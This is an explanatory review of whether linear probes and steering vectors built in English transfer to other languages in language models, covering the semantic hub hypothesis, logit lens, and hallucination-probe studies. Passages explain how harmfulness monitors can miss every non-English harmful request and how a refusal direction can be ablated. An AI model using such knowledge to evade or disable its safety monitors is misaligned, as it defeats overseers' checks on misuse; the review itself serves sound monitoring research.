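# Transfer of probes and steering vectors across languages and modalities in language models

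## What probes and steering vectors are, and what it means for them to transfer

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. A probe is a small classifier that uses the intermediate numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which an operator adds to the intermediate ones while the model runs to change what it writes. Neither tool requires retraining the model, and both take little compute. Google DeepMind already runs probes on its commercial Gemini models to catch misuse such as requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

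Researchers build most probes and steering vectors from English text, but people use the same models in many other languages and with code, images and sound. A probe or steering vector transfers if it works on a different kind of input from the one it was built on. "Transfer" can refer to several different claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

### The residual stream

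Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. Writing h(ℓ) for a token's vector after layer ℓ, and g(ℓ) for whatever that layer computed:

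h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + g(ℓ)

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to one another. From here on, "activations" means the values in the residual stream. The vector has 2,304 entries in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

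Two properties of the residual stream make probes and steering vectors possible. First, layers read from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries, so a linear probe, which also takes a weighted sum, has a fair chance of picking up something the model itself uses. Second, layers write to the stream by adding to it, so a steering vector added from outside enters the same sum and stays there until a later layer removes it.

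### Probes

A linear probe computes one number from the activation vector x:

score = w · x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one per entry of x. The dot product w · x multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results, and b is a constant offset. A monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Training a probe requires labeled examples. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones full of alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Tsatsos ran each prompt through the model, recorded the residual stream at one layer, averaged it over the last eight tokens, and fitted a logistic regression, which finds the w and b that best predict the labels. The threshold is a separate choice. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on a second dataset by weighing missed attacks against false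 alarms. Running the trained probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful requests score 3 and 7 and two harmless ones score 1 and 5. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The calculation uses no threshold, and adding 100 to every score would not change the result.

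A probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may not be the property it was built to detect. To check for this, Tsatsos compared probes with a classifier that used only the text of the prompts. On the training benchmark, the probes did clearly better (AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73). On prompts from another source, their AUROC advantage fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded dangerous. This kind of error could limit transfer across languages, because a probe that had partly learned English trigger words would find few of those cues in Thai.

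### Steering vectors

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to average a model's activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other, a method called difference in means. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a vector v called the refusal direction. Steering then replaces an activation x with x + αv, where α sets the steering strength. Ablation instead removes the direction by subtracting from x its component along v.

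An example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful requests produce the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 1). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is v = (3, 4). A new, harmless request arrives at (2, 2). Steering it with α = 0.5 gives

(2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (3.5, 4)

which lies close to the harmful group, and a chat model pushed this way will tend to refuse a request it would otherwise have answered.

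The same vector can serve as a probe. With w = (3, 4) and b = −19.5, which makes the score zero halfway between the two means, the new request scores −5.5 before steering and +7 after it. But w = (0, 1) separates the groups more cleanly because it ignores the first coordinate, the only one that varies within each group. Trained probes generally give less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot, so they point in a different direction from the difference in means.

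Steering strength also has to be chosen carefully. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, steered Gemma 2 2B to stop wrapping its output in code formatting. The vector had no effect below a strength of α = 2.5 and worked every time above 3.5. Steering too strongly can damage unrelated behaviour, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare steering vectors only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

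### Cosine similarity and its chance level

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the two probes above, (3, 4) and (0, 1), it is 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.8.

A cosine similarity that would look small in two dimensions can be well above chance in thousands. The dot product of two random vectors with d entries is a sum of d terms with random signs, so its typical size grows only like √d, while the product of the vectors' lengths grows like d. The cosine of two unrelated vectors is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, which is 1/64, or roughly 0.016, for vectors with 4,096 entries. A cosine of 0.24 between an English direction and a Korean one would be about fifteen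 times the chance level, so the two would clearly have something in common. But the angle between them would be 76 degrees, so they would be far from the same direction. Writers on this subject sometimes report only one of these two facts.

The 1/√d figure assumes vectors whose entries scatter around zero, as *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) explains. Real activations share a large common component and have a few extremely large entries. Tsatsos found that this made cosines between unscaled directions vary from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single model family, and did not interpret them. Control directions built the same way from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", give a more reliable baseline, and Tsatsos built 38 of them.

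### Four questions under one word

The source is the language or modality (text, image or sound) used to build a probe or steering vector, and the target is the one it is applied to. Transfer is zero-shot if no training examples came from the target. English is the usual source because most of the data are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 113 of the 144 open safety datasets reviewed in *SafetyPrompts* (2024) are English-only. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) points out that English also dominates the text on which most models train.

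"The probe transfers" or "the vector transfers" may then be an answer to any of these:

1. Does the probe still rank cases correctly in the target, with harmful requests above harmless ones?
2. Does its threshold still hold, with about the same misses and false alarms as before?
3. Does adding the vector still change the model's behaviour?
4. Do a direction built from the source and one built from the target point the same way?

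According to the semantic hub hypothesis, a model processes all its inputs in one shared space. This gives some reason to hope that the answer to all four questions is yes, but each still needs to be tested separately.

A probe can still rank examples correctly in another language when its threshold no longer works. With the earlier toy probe, where w = (3, 4), b = −19.5 and the alarm is at zero, this could happen if every activation in the other language were four units lower on the second coordinate.

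| Request | Source activation | Score | Target activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 5) | 9.5 | (3, 1) | −6.5 |
| Harmful | (5, 5) | 15.5 | (5, 1) | −0.5 |
| Harmless | (0, 1) | −15.5 | (0, −3) | −31.5 |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | −9.5 | (2, −3) | −25.5 |

The AUROC is 1.0 and the difference in means is (3, 4) in both languages, so the directions have a cosine of exactly 1. The monitor still misses every harmful request in the target language. A similar failure occurs between English datasets. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark and found that it caught 19% to 34% of those in another, although the AUROC there was still well above chance, at 0.67 to 0.84. Calibration, or how well a probe's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, can fail in the same way.

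A probe can classify well even if its direction steers poorly, and this happens even within one language. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). A probe separated invented places from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, yet adding the difference in means made the model fabricate more answers, the opposite of the intended effect. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared two probes for truth that classified about equally well. On a scale where 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently true, adding the logistic regression direction to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.13, and adding the difference in means scored 0.77. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were close, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively. Sadeghi and Becker found the same gap for truthfulness in three newer models,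 where the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means, but for sentiment it steered about as well. The gap probably arises because probes use any predictive pattern, including patterns that later layers hardly use. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large downstream effect, steering improved substantially, and median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

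A direction can also steer a model well without being a good classifier. Marks and Tegmark took one direction from text that contained no facts and differed only in how probable it was. This direction classified truth poorly but worked surprisingly well for steering.

Cosine is the easiest of the four measures to compute, but it is the weakest guide. If both classes form spherical clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them. Suppose the class means in the target lie four standard deviations apart, so that the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.998. A source probe with a cosine of 0.24 would keep 0.96 standard deviations and have an AUROC of about 0.75, which is useful but much worse. Real clouds are not spherical, and the formula can be far off. Galeone and colleagues built two detectors for invented places that each had an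 AUROC near 1, yet the cosine between them was 0.11. Activations can also move at right angles to w without changing the probe's score. Tsatsos compared models with successors trained from them and found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, while the old probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.03 on the training benchmark.

For steering, a cosine of 0.24 means that the vector's component along the target's own direction is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The perpendicular component is 97% as long as the whole vector, and its effects are unknown. Even when the two directions are parallel, the effect of steering can still differ between languages, because it depends on how later layers process the sum of the steering vector and the model's existing activation, and that activation varies by language.

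### What a fair test compares

A success rate in the target means little by itself, and three comparisons give it a scale.

The first is a probe or steering vector built in the target itself, which shows how well one can work there. Kyriakou and colleagues call theirs an oracle probe. Sadeghi and Becker divide the transferred probe's AUROC above 0.5 by that of the target's own probe, so a transferred probe at 0.7 keeps half of a native probe's advantage over chance when the native probe scores 0.9. This comparison depends on the native tool working. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, insists on checking each probe within its own language first, because a probe that performs at chance there has nothing to transfer, and a weak result in the target may reflect a bad probe rather than a separate representation.

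When a tool built from English data fails in another language, testing one built from several languages' pooled data can help explain why. *PRISM* (2026) estimates one direction from five languages together, tests it alongside five single-language directions, and keeps Arabic out of the estimation to use as a new target. If the pooled tool succeeds where the English one fails, a usable common direction exists, and the English tool had probably picked up something peculiar to English. If only a tool built from the target language's own data works, the case for a shared direction is much weaker.

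Steering experiments also need a random direction of the same length as a control, because any large enough change to a model's activations alters its behavior. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting ignorance on questions where the models' wrong answers were unstable. Abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, but a random vector with the same side effects on neutral text also raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. Cross-lingual experiments need a separate control for each target language, since a model's behavior may be easier to disrupt in some languages than in others. Rahbar averages the effects of twenty random directions per target language and counts only the steering effect above that average.

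## The semantic hub hypothesis and what it predicts

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models represent different kinds of input, such as English, Chinese, Python and photographs, in one shared region of activation space rather than a separate region for each. On their account, early layers map inputs into this shared region, where similar meanings lie close together. Middle layers compute there, and late layers turn the result back into the input's own form. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe combines information from areas specialised in sight, hearing and other senses.

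Whether a probe or steering vector built in the common space works for every input depends on what the inputs share there, which the hypothesis leaves largely unspecified.

### The similarity claim and the anchoring claim

Wu and colleagues turn the idea into two inequalities. Write M(s) for a model's activation at the last token of a text s, in some middle layer, and sim for a similarity measure such as the cosine. The similarity claim is that a sentence lies closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the other language:

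sim(M(English sentence), M(its Chinese translation)) > sim(M(English sentence), M(unrelated Chinese sentence))

The comparison is relative because raw cosines between activations are hard to interpret.

The anchoring claim applies to models trained mostly on one language, usually English. Suppose such a model reads the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to" and has to continue. In the middle layers, the claim goes, its activation lies closer to the English word "write" than to the Chinese word for it:

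sim(M(Chinese text), English next word) > sim(M(Chinese text), Chinese next word)

This second inequality compares an activation with a word, which requires a way of reading words off activations.

### The logit lens

A language model has an output vector o(t) for every token t in its vocabulary. After the last layer, L, it takes the dot product of each output vector with the activation h(L) and converts the results into probabilities:

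p(t) = exp(o(t) · h(L)) / Σ exp(o(u) · h(L)), summing over all tokens u

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the same formula to the activation from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

Suppose a vocabulary has two words, "flower" with the output vector (1, 0, 0) and its Chinese translation with (0, 1, 0). For a middle-layer activation of (3, 1, 0), the logit lens computes scores of 3 and 1, which give "flower" a probability of 88%. If later layers move the activation to (1, 4, 0), the Chinese word gets 95%. But an activation of (3, 1, 5) gives the same result as (3, 1, 0), because both output vectors are zero in the third coordinate. Later layers may use that coordinate, and a probe can read it, but the logit lens cannot detect it.

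Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, had already used this method on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They wrote prompts with one obvious answer, such as four French words, each with its Chinese translation, followed by "fleur" (flower). In the 70-billion-parameter version, the lens showed no clear prediction for the first 40 of 80 layers. It showed the English word from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word replaced it only in the last ten layers.

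Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with concepts, rather than translating into English and back. They suggest that these concepts lie nearer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. They measured how closely each activation lined up with the model's output vectors, on a scale where a typical output vector scores 100%, and found only about 20% until layer 70. Most of the activation therefore pointed in directions that the lens could not detect.

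### Tests on English and Chinese text

Wu and colleagues tested the similarity claim on 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 and Llama 3, trained mostly on English; Baichuan 2, trained mostly on Chinese; and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix. They added "This represents" or its Chinese equivalent to each sentence because the models tended to switch back to their main language after a complete sentence. Translations had a higher cosine similarity than mismatched sentences, including in BLOOM, and the gap was most prominent in the middle layers.

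The test of the anchoring claim used the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages as input to Llama 3. At each layer, it compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of the first token of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English token was more probable than the Chinese one. The test covered only places where the next token was a whole Chinese word with a dictionary translation, which excludes a good deal of ordinary text.

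A broader test on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences measured which language the lens's predictions belonged to overall. In the English-dominated models, Chinese input again passed through a stage closer to English. In Baichuan 2, the middle layers were closer to Chinese when the input was English. BLOOM had no dominant language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning.

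In BLOOM, translations lay close together although no language anchored them, so one of the two claims can hold without the other. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, confirmed this with models they trained. They broke each model's computation into features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and measured how evenly each feature responded to different languages. In 12-layer models trained on five languages, features were most multilingual in the middle layers, whether English made up 90% of the text or 20%. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern, so a shared space does not require English to have any special status inside the model.

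### Evidence that models use the shared space

Similar activations could be a by-product of training with no effect on the output. To test this, Wu and colleagues steered Llama 2 and Llama 3 as they continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They ran the words "Good" and "Bad" through the model, subtracted one activation from the other at layer 17, multiplied the difference by five, and added it at the same layer while the model processed the text. They repeated this with "Bueno" and "Malo" for Spanish and the equivalent Chinese words for Chinese. A separate classifier scored the sentiment of the continuations.

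The English words changed sentiment about as well as the native ones, and sometimes better, with little loss of fluency or relevance. In some cases, though, the native words worked poorly. When used to make Llama 2's Spanish more negative, the Spanish words left the average sentiment score almost unchanged (0.143, against 0.144 without steering), while the English words lowered it to 0.097. When used to make its Chinese more positive, the Chinese words badly damaged fluency in at least some runs, but the English words did not. The comparison also lacked a random vector of the same size, but such a vector would not be expected to shift sentiment in a chosen direction, so the result is still fair evidence that sentiment has a common direction in these languages. The same paper reports successful interventions on arithmetic, code, images and sound.

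Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that steering vectors computed from English worked better on French, German, Dutch and Mandarin text than vectors computed from the language of the text itself. If that holds generally, the performance of a native vector is not always an upper limit for a transferred one.

The most informative experiment is probably that of Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, because it tested how the model combines a concept with a language. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. One prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time:

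| Layer of the copied activation | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The output language thus enters the activation several layers before the concept does. Two explanations fit this result. The model might represent "book" independently of language, or it might have a separate concept of "book" for each language, such as German or Russian.

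To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over prompts in five input languages and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model produced the Chinese word for "book" with a higher probability than when the activation came from a single language. If each concept were tied to its language, averaging across languages should have garbled the concept. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come from averaging alone. The result held in five more models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, the latter trained specifically to be multilingual. All the concepts tested were simple, and most were things that can be drawn.

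### Larger and newer models

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three. The researchers then suppressed the "antonym" features and put in "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. This took about four times the features' natural strength, fairly consistently across the three languages.

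The study also measured feature overlap between translations of the same paragraph, dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did, and the gain was especially large between languages with different scripts. English was still favored in some ways. The multilingual features for "large" connected more strongly to the English word than to the French or Chinese words, which relied more on additional language-specific features.

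Overlap also depends on how much text the model has processed. In preliminary work, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared English paragraphs with their French translations and found more overlap in the last sentence than in the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the opposite trend, so the increase seems to reflect meaning. An English probe may therefore work less well on a one-line request in another language than on a long conversation, although this work did not test probes.

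Some languages fit the shared space better than others. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that in the reasoning model R1-Qwen-32B, languages with a lot of training text had activations more similar to those for English. Harrasse and colleagues traced some failures outside English to weak groups of multilingual features in the middle layers, and others to weak features near the output. Arabic had a further problem because the models often split its words into several tokens, which the first layers had to reassemble. The case for a shared space is thus weakest for low-resource languages, which also have the least data for training a native probe.

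Which layer to use is also unclear. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how many more concepts were active on both an English sentence and its Mandarin translation than on both sentences of a mismatched pair. The difference was near zero in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, and larger in Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, it peaked at layer 10. Yet *LinguaMap* (2026) found that English words dominate the same model's logit lens output until about layer 55. The layers where English words dominate are therefore not necessarily those where meaning is most widely shared. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared several ways of estimating a model's internal language. For a given model and method, the estimates changed little between subject areas, but the pattern across layers could differ substantially between models.

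### From a shared space to a working tool

The similarity claim is about whole sentences. A harmfulness probe transfers between languages only if the difference between the representations of harmful and harmless requests points in the same direction in both. This condition can fail completely even if the similarity claim holds for every sentence.

In the example below, the first two coordinates represent the topic and the third represents harmfulness, with opposite signs in the two languages.

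| Request | English activation | Chinese activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about weapons | (4, 0, 1) | (4, 0, −1) |
| Harmful, about drugs | (−4, 0, 1) | (−4, 0, −1) |
| Harmless, about cooking | (0, 4, −1) | (0, 4, 1) |
| Harmless, about travel | (0, −4, −1) | (0, −4, 1) |

Every English request has a cosine similarity of about 0.88 with its own translation and at most 0.06 with any other Chinese request, so the similarity claim holds by a wide margin. But the difference in means, harmful minus harmless, is (0, 0, 2) in English and (0, 0, −2) in Chinese. A probe that uses the third coordinate therefore has an AUROC of 1.0 in English and 0.0 in Chinese, where it ranks every harmless request above every harmful one. The English steering vector for harmfulness would push Chinese requests towards the harmless group.

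This can happen because the topic accounts for most of each vector. If a property contributes a share s of an activation's squared length, reversing its sign in one language lowers the cosine between translations from 1 to 1 − 2s. In the example, s is 1/17. For a property that contributes 1%, reversal lowers the cosine only to 0.98. *LinguaMap* reports similarities of 0.97 to 0.99 in middle layers and infers that meaning there hardly depends on language. That may be true, but similarities this high could occur even if a minor property such as harmfulness pointed in opposite directions in the two languages.

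The directions could also be unrelated instead of opposite. If Chinese stored harmfulness in a fourth coordinate, translations would still have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but the English probe would give all Chinese requests the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a readout works across languages, whether matching answers point the same way, and whether they occupy the same small set of dimensions, which they can do while pointing in different directions.

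The experiment by Dumas and colleagues supports a stronger structure, in which an activation is roughly the sum of a concept part c and a language part l. The language part then cancels out of the difference in means:

(c_harmful + l) − (c_harmless + l) = c_harmful − c_harmless

If harmfulness fit this additive version of the hypothesis, an English probe would rank Chinese requests as well as English ones, and the two languages would have the same steering vector. The probe's English threshold would still often fail to transfer, as in the earlier toy example, because every Chinese score would shift by w · (l_Chinese − l_English). There is reason to expect something close to this, because the same later layers process every language. If those layers contain one mechanism for refusing, harmfulness has to be represented in a form that mechanism can use, whatever the language of the request.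 But evidence about words like "book" and "lemon" does not show that a judgment about a whole request works the same way.

Two languages can have much the same internal structure in a model and still share almost no directions. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model on two copies of English that used different tokens, so that they acted as two languages with identical content. Much the same tokens were near one another in both copies, yet the average cosine between a token's vector and its counterpart's was only 0.012. A single linear map fitted on some tokens raised the cosine to 0.560 on others. A probe trained on one copy would therefore fail on the other, though applying such a map first might fix it if paired examples were available. Models that did transfer knowledge between the copies also had much higher cosines between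 counterparts. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) likewise treats alignment as something more than similarity, and connects it to zero-shot transfer.

The best-known evidence against inferring transfer from alignment comes from *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024). Hua and colleagues trained small transformers on records of Othello games in invented languages, each with its own tokens for the moves. They then trained a probe to read the board state from activations in one language and applied it to another. With no shared tokens, the probe got 53% of the squares right for a pair of simple languages. With four shared tokens it got 97%, about as good as a probe tested on the language it was trained on.

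Even alignment this good did not make learning in one language carry over to the other. Hua and colleagues trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, then fine-tuned them on a wider range of games in one language. The models got better at playing in that language and worse in the other, even when the representations were well aligned. The improvement carried over only when the models had to predict moves for both languages in a common set of output tokens.

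This result concerns fine-tuning and does not extend to probes, which transferred almost perfectly in these models. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, probably including those that turn a board state into moves in a particular language. Interventions also transferred. When Hua and colleagues used a probe to edit the board state inside an aligned model, the average error in its predicted moves was 0.20 with the other language's probe and 0.19 with the language's own. In a model without alignment, the average errors were 2.75 and 0.28.

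More worrying for monitoring, the appendix reports that some probes, when applied to a second language, recover the board almost perfectly but with black and white swapped. Hua and colleagues counted these boards as correct, which was reasonable because they were testing whether the languages shared information. A monitor with the same fault would clear harmful requests and flag harmless ones. A few labeled examples in the target language would reveal the fault, because the AUROC would be far below 0.5, but a measure of representational similarity might not.

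## Whether a probe trained in one language ranks cases correctly in another

Probes often keep much of their ranking ability in a new language, but the losses vary widely. In the studies below, AUROC in the new language ranged from 0.41 to 1.0. The layer a probe uses and the difficulty of the test seem to matter at least as much as the choice of languages.

Most of the evidence concerns hallucinations, which here means factually wrong answers. Researchers ask a model questions, mark its answers, and train a probe to predict the marks from the model's activations. They again compare the transferred probe with a native probe. Sadeghi and Becker's measure makes different tests comparable. It is the share of the native probe's advantage over 0.5 that the transferred probe keeps.

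### A French probe in five other languages

Kyriakou and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B short factual questions in six languages. One of their two datasets, MKQA, supplied up to 5,237 questions per language, translated by humans from English. GPT-4.1 models graded the answers, and their grades matched native speakers' grades in 90.3% of a sample. French was the main source language because the set included a close relative, Spanish, and English could then serve as a target.

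The table gives the AUROC on MKQA of probes at the last token of the answer.

| Target | Qwen3: French probe | Qwen3: English probe | Qwen3: native probe | Llama 3.1: French probe | Llama 3.1: English probe | Llama 3.1: native probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | – | 0.77 | 0.82 | – | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| English | 0.70 | – | 0.78 | 0.76 | – | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
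| Polish | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

On Qwen3, the French probe ranked Spanish and Russian answers about as well as native probes did. It kept about 70% of the native advantage in English and Polish, and 38% in Japanese. On Llama 3.1, the French probe scored within 0.05 of the native probe in every language.

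On average across language pairs, probes transferred best between closely related languages with the same script, and Kyriakou and colleagues conclude that ranking gets worse with linguistic distance. But distance explains the individual results poorly. French and English are both far from Japanese, yet the French probe ranked Japanese cases badly on Qwen3 and well on Llama 3.1, while the English probe did the reverse. On both models, the French probe did better in Russian than in Polish, although Polish shares the Latin alphabet with French.

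English had no advantage as the probe's training language, which is a little surprising given how much English these models were trained on. Over the four languages other than French and English, the French and English probes both averaged 0.75 on Qwen3. On Llama 3.1, the French probe averaged 0.77 and the English probe 0.71.

Poor transfer to Japanese may be partly due to how training picks a direction. When Kyriakou and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the French probe's score on Qwen3 had a standard deviation of 0.04 in Japanese and 0.01 in French. Several directions seem to separate right from wrong French answers about equally well, but some work better than others in Japanese. A difference-in-means probe built from the same French data at a middle layer scored 0.83 in Japanese but only 0.67 in French, so nobody would have chosen it from the French results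 alone. On the second dataset, its Japanese score fell to 0.52.

The second dataset consisted of 4,215 exam questions from Global-MMLU that make sense without multiple-choice options. On these questions, the French probe's results on Qwen3 were more even across languages. It scored 0.03 to 0.08 below the native probes in all five languages, including Japanese (0.72 against 0.79).

Probes at the last token of the question, before the model has answered, ranked cases less well even in the language they were trained in. With Qwen3 on MKQA, the probe trained in French scored 0.73 in French. In English it scored 0.70, the same as the probe trained in English, but in Japanese it scored 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the probe trained in Japanese.

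Sequence likelihood, the average probability a model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, is a strong baseline that needs no training data in any language. With Qwen3 on MKQA, it scored between 0.79 and 0.82 in all six languages. It matched the French probe in Spanish and Russian and beat it by 0.09 to 0.17 in Polish, English and Japanese. With Llama 3.1, the French probe was slightly ahead in four of the five target languages. A correctness probe that transfers may therefore be detecting mainly the model's uncertainty, much of which is also visible in its output probabilities.

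### Middle layers and the last layer

The probes of Kyriakou and colleagues draw on every layer at once. Each layer ℓ gets a weight α(ℓ), the weights are positive and sum to one, and the same direction v applies to all layers:

score = Σ α(ℓ) × (v · h(ℓ)) + b

Training fits v, b and the layer weights together. A final step converts the score into a probability without changing the ranking.

At the last token of the answer, the learned weights were small for early layers and larger for middle layers. They hardly depended on the source language, differing less between languages than between training runs with different random seeds.

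A large weight does not prove that a layer is useful, so the researchers also disabled layers, three neighbouring ones at a time. In one version they set those layers' weights to zero and rescaled the rest, and in another they swapped the layers' scores with scores from other questions. Disabling middle layers worsened the results most, while disabling late layers sometimes improved results in new languages, probably because the probe had learned cues from those layers that were specific to the source language.

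A probe that weighted all layers equally ranked cases about as well as the one with learned weights, and disabling its layers produced nearly the same pattern. This makes it more likely that the middle layers carry the transferable signal. Wu and colleagues also found the clearest similarity between translations in those layers.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) used only the last layer, and their English detectors transferred much worse. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Their detector is a small neural network with 256 hidden units rather than a linear probe. Its input is either the last layer's attention output or its fully connected activations, taken when the model produces the first token of its answer.

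The table shows the attention version, averaged over the four models, on two of the five datasets. One asks for the capitals of countries, counties and other places. The other has multiple-choice science questions from Global-MMLU, which has no Urdu version. The pooled detector was trained on all the languages together, including the target.

| Dataset | Detector | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
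|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | English-trained | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Capitals | Pooled | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Capitals | Native | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Science | English-trained | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | – |
| Science | Pooled | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | – |
| Science | Native | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | – |

On the capitals dataset, the English detector kept half of the native detector's advantage in German, 20% to 30% in Hindi and Bengali, and 10% in Urdu. Datta and colleagues report AUROC losses of 19% to 34%, but these figures match the drop divided by the English detector's score, which is lower than the native detector's. As a share of the native detector's score, the losses are 16% to 26%. On two other datasets of simple facts, AUROC fell by 0.18 to 0.34.

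The models' average accuracy on capitals fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu, yet the native detector's AUROC fell only from 0.80 to 0.70. The Urdu activations still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but differently from the English activations, so the poor transfer was not due to a lack of information about correctness.

On the two sets of Global-MMLU questions, science and humanities, the English detectors lost only 0.02 to 0.07. The answer format is a likely reason. The multiple-choice prompts require a single letter from A to D in every language, whereas an answer about a capital begins in the script of the question. Since the last layer mainly determines the next token, a detector trained there on English capitals will probably learn something about English words. Using letters as answers removes much of that difference between languages. Averaging over up to ten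 tokens of the answer did not solve the problem. Across the three models tested, the English detector averaged 0.58 in Urdu, compared with 0.74 for the detector trained in Urdu. Datta and colleagues did not repeat the experiment at middle layers, which would be the obvious check.

An invented example illustrates the failure by having right and wrong answers swap places in Urdu. But the four models scored between 0.41 and 0.57 on Urdu capitals, which looks more like nearly unrelated directions than opposite ones.

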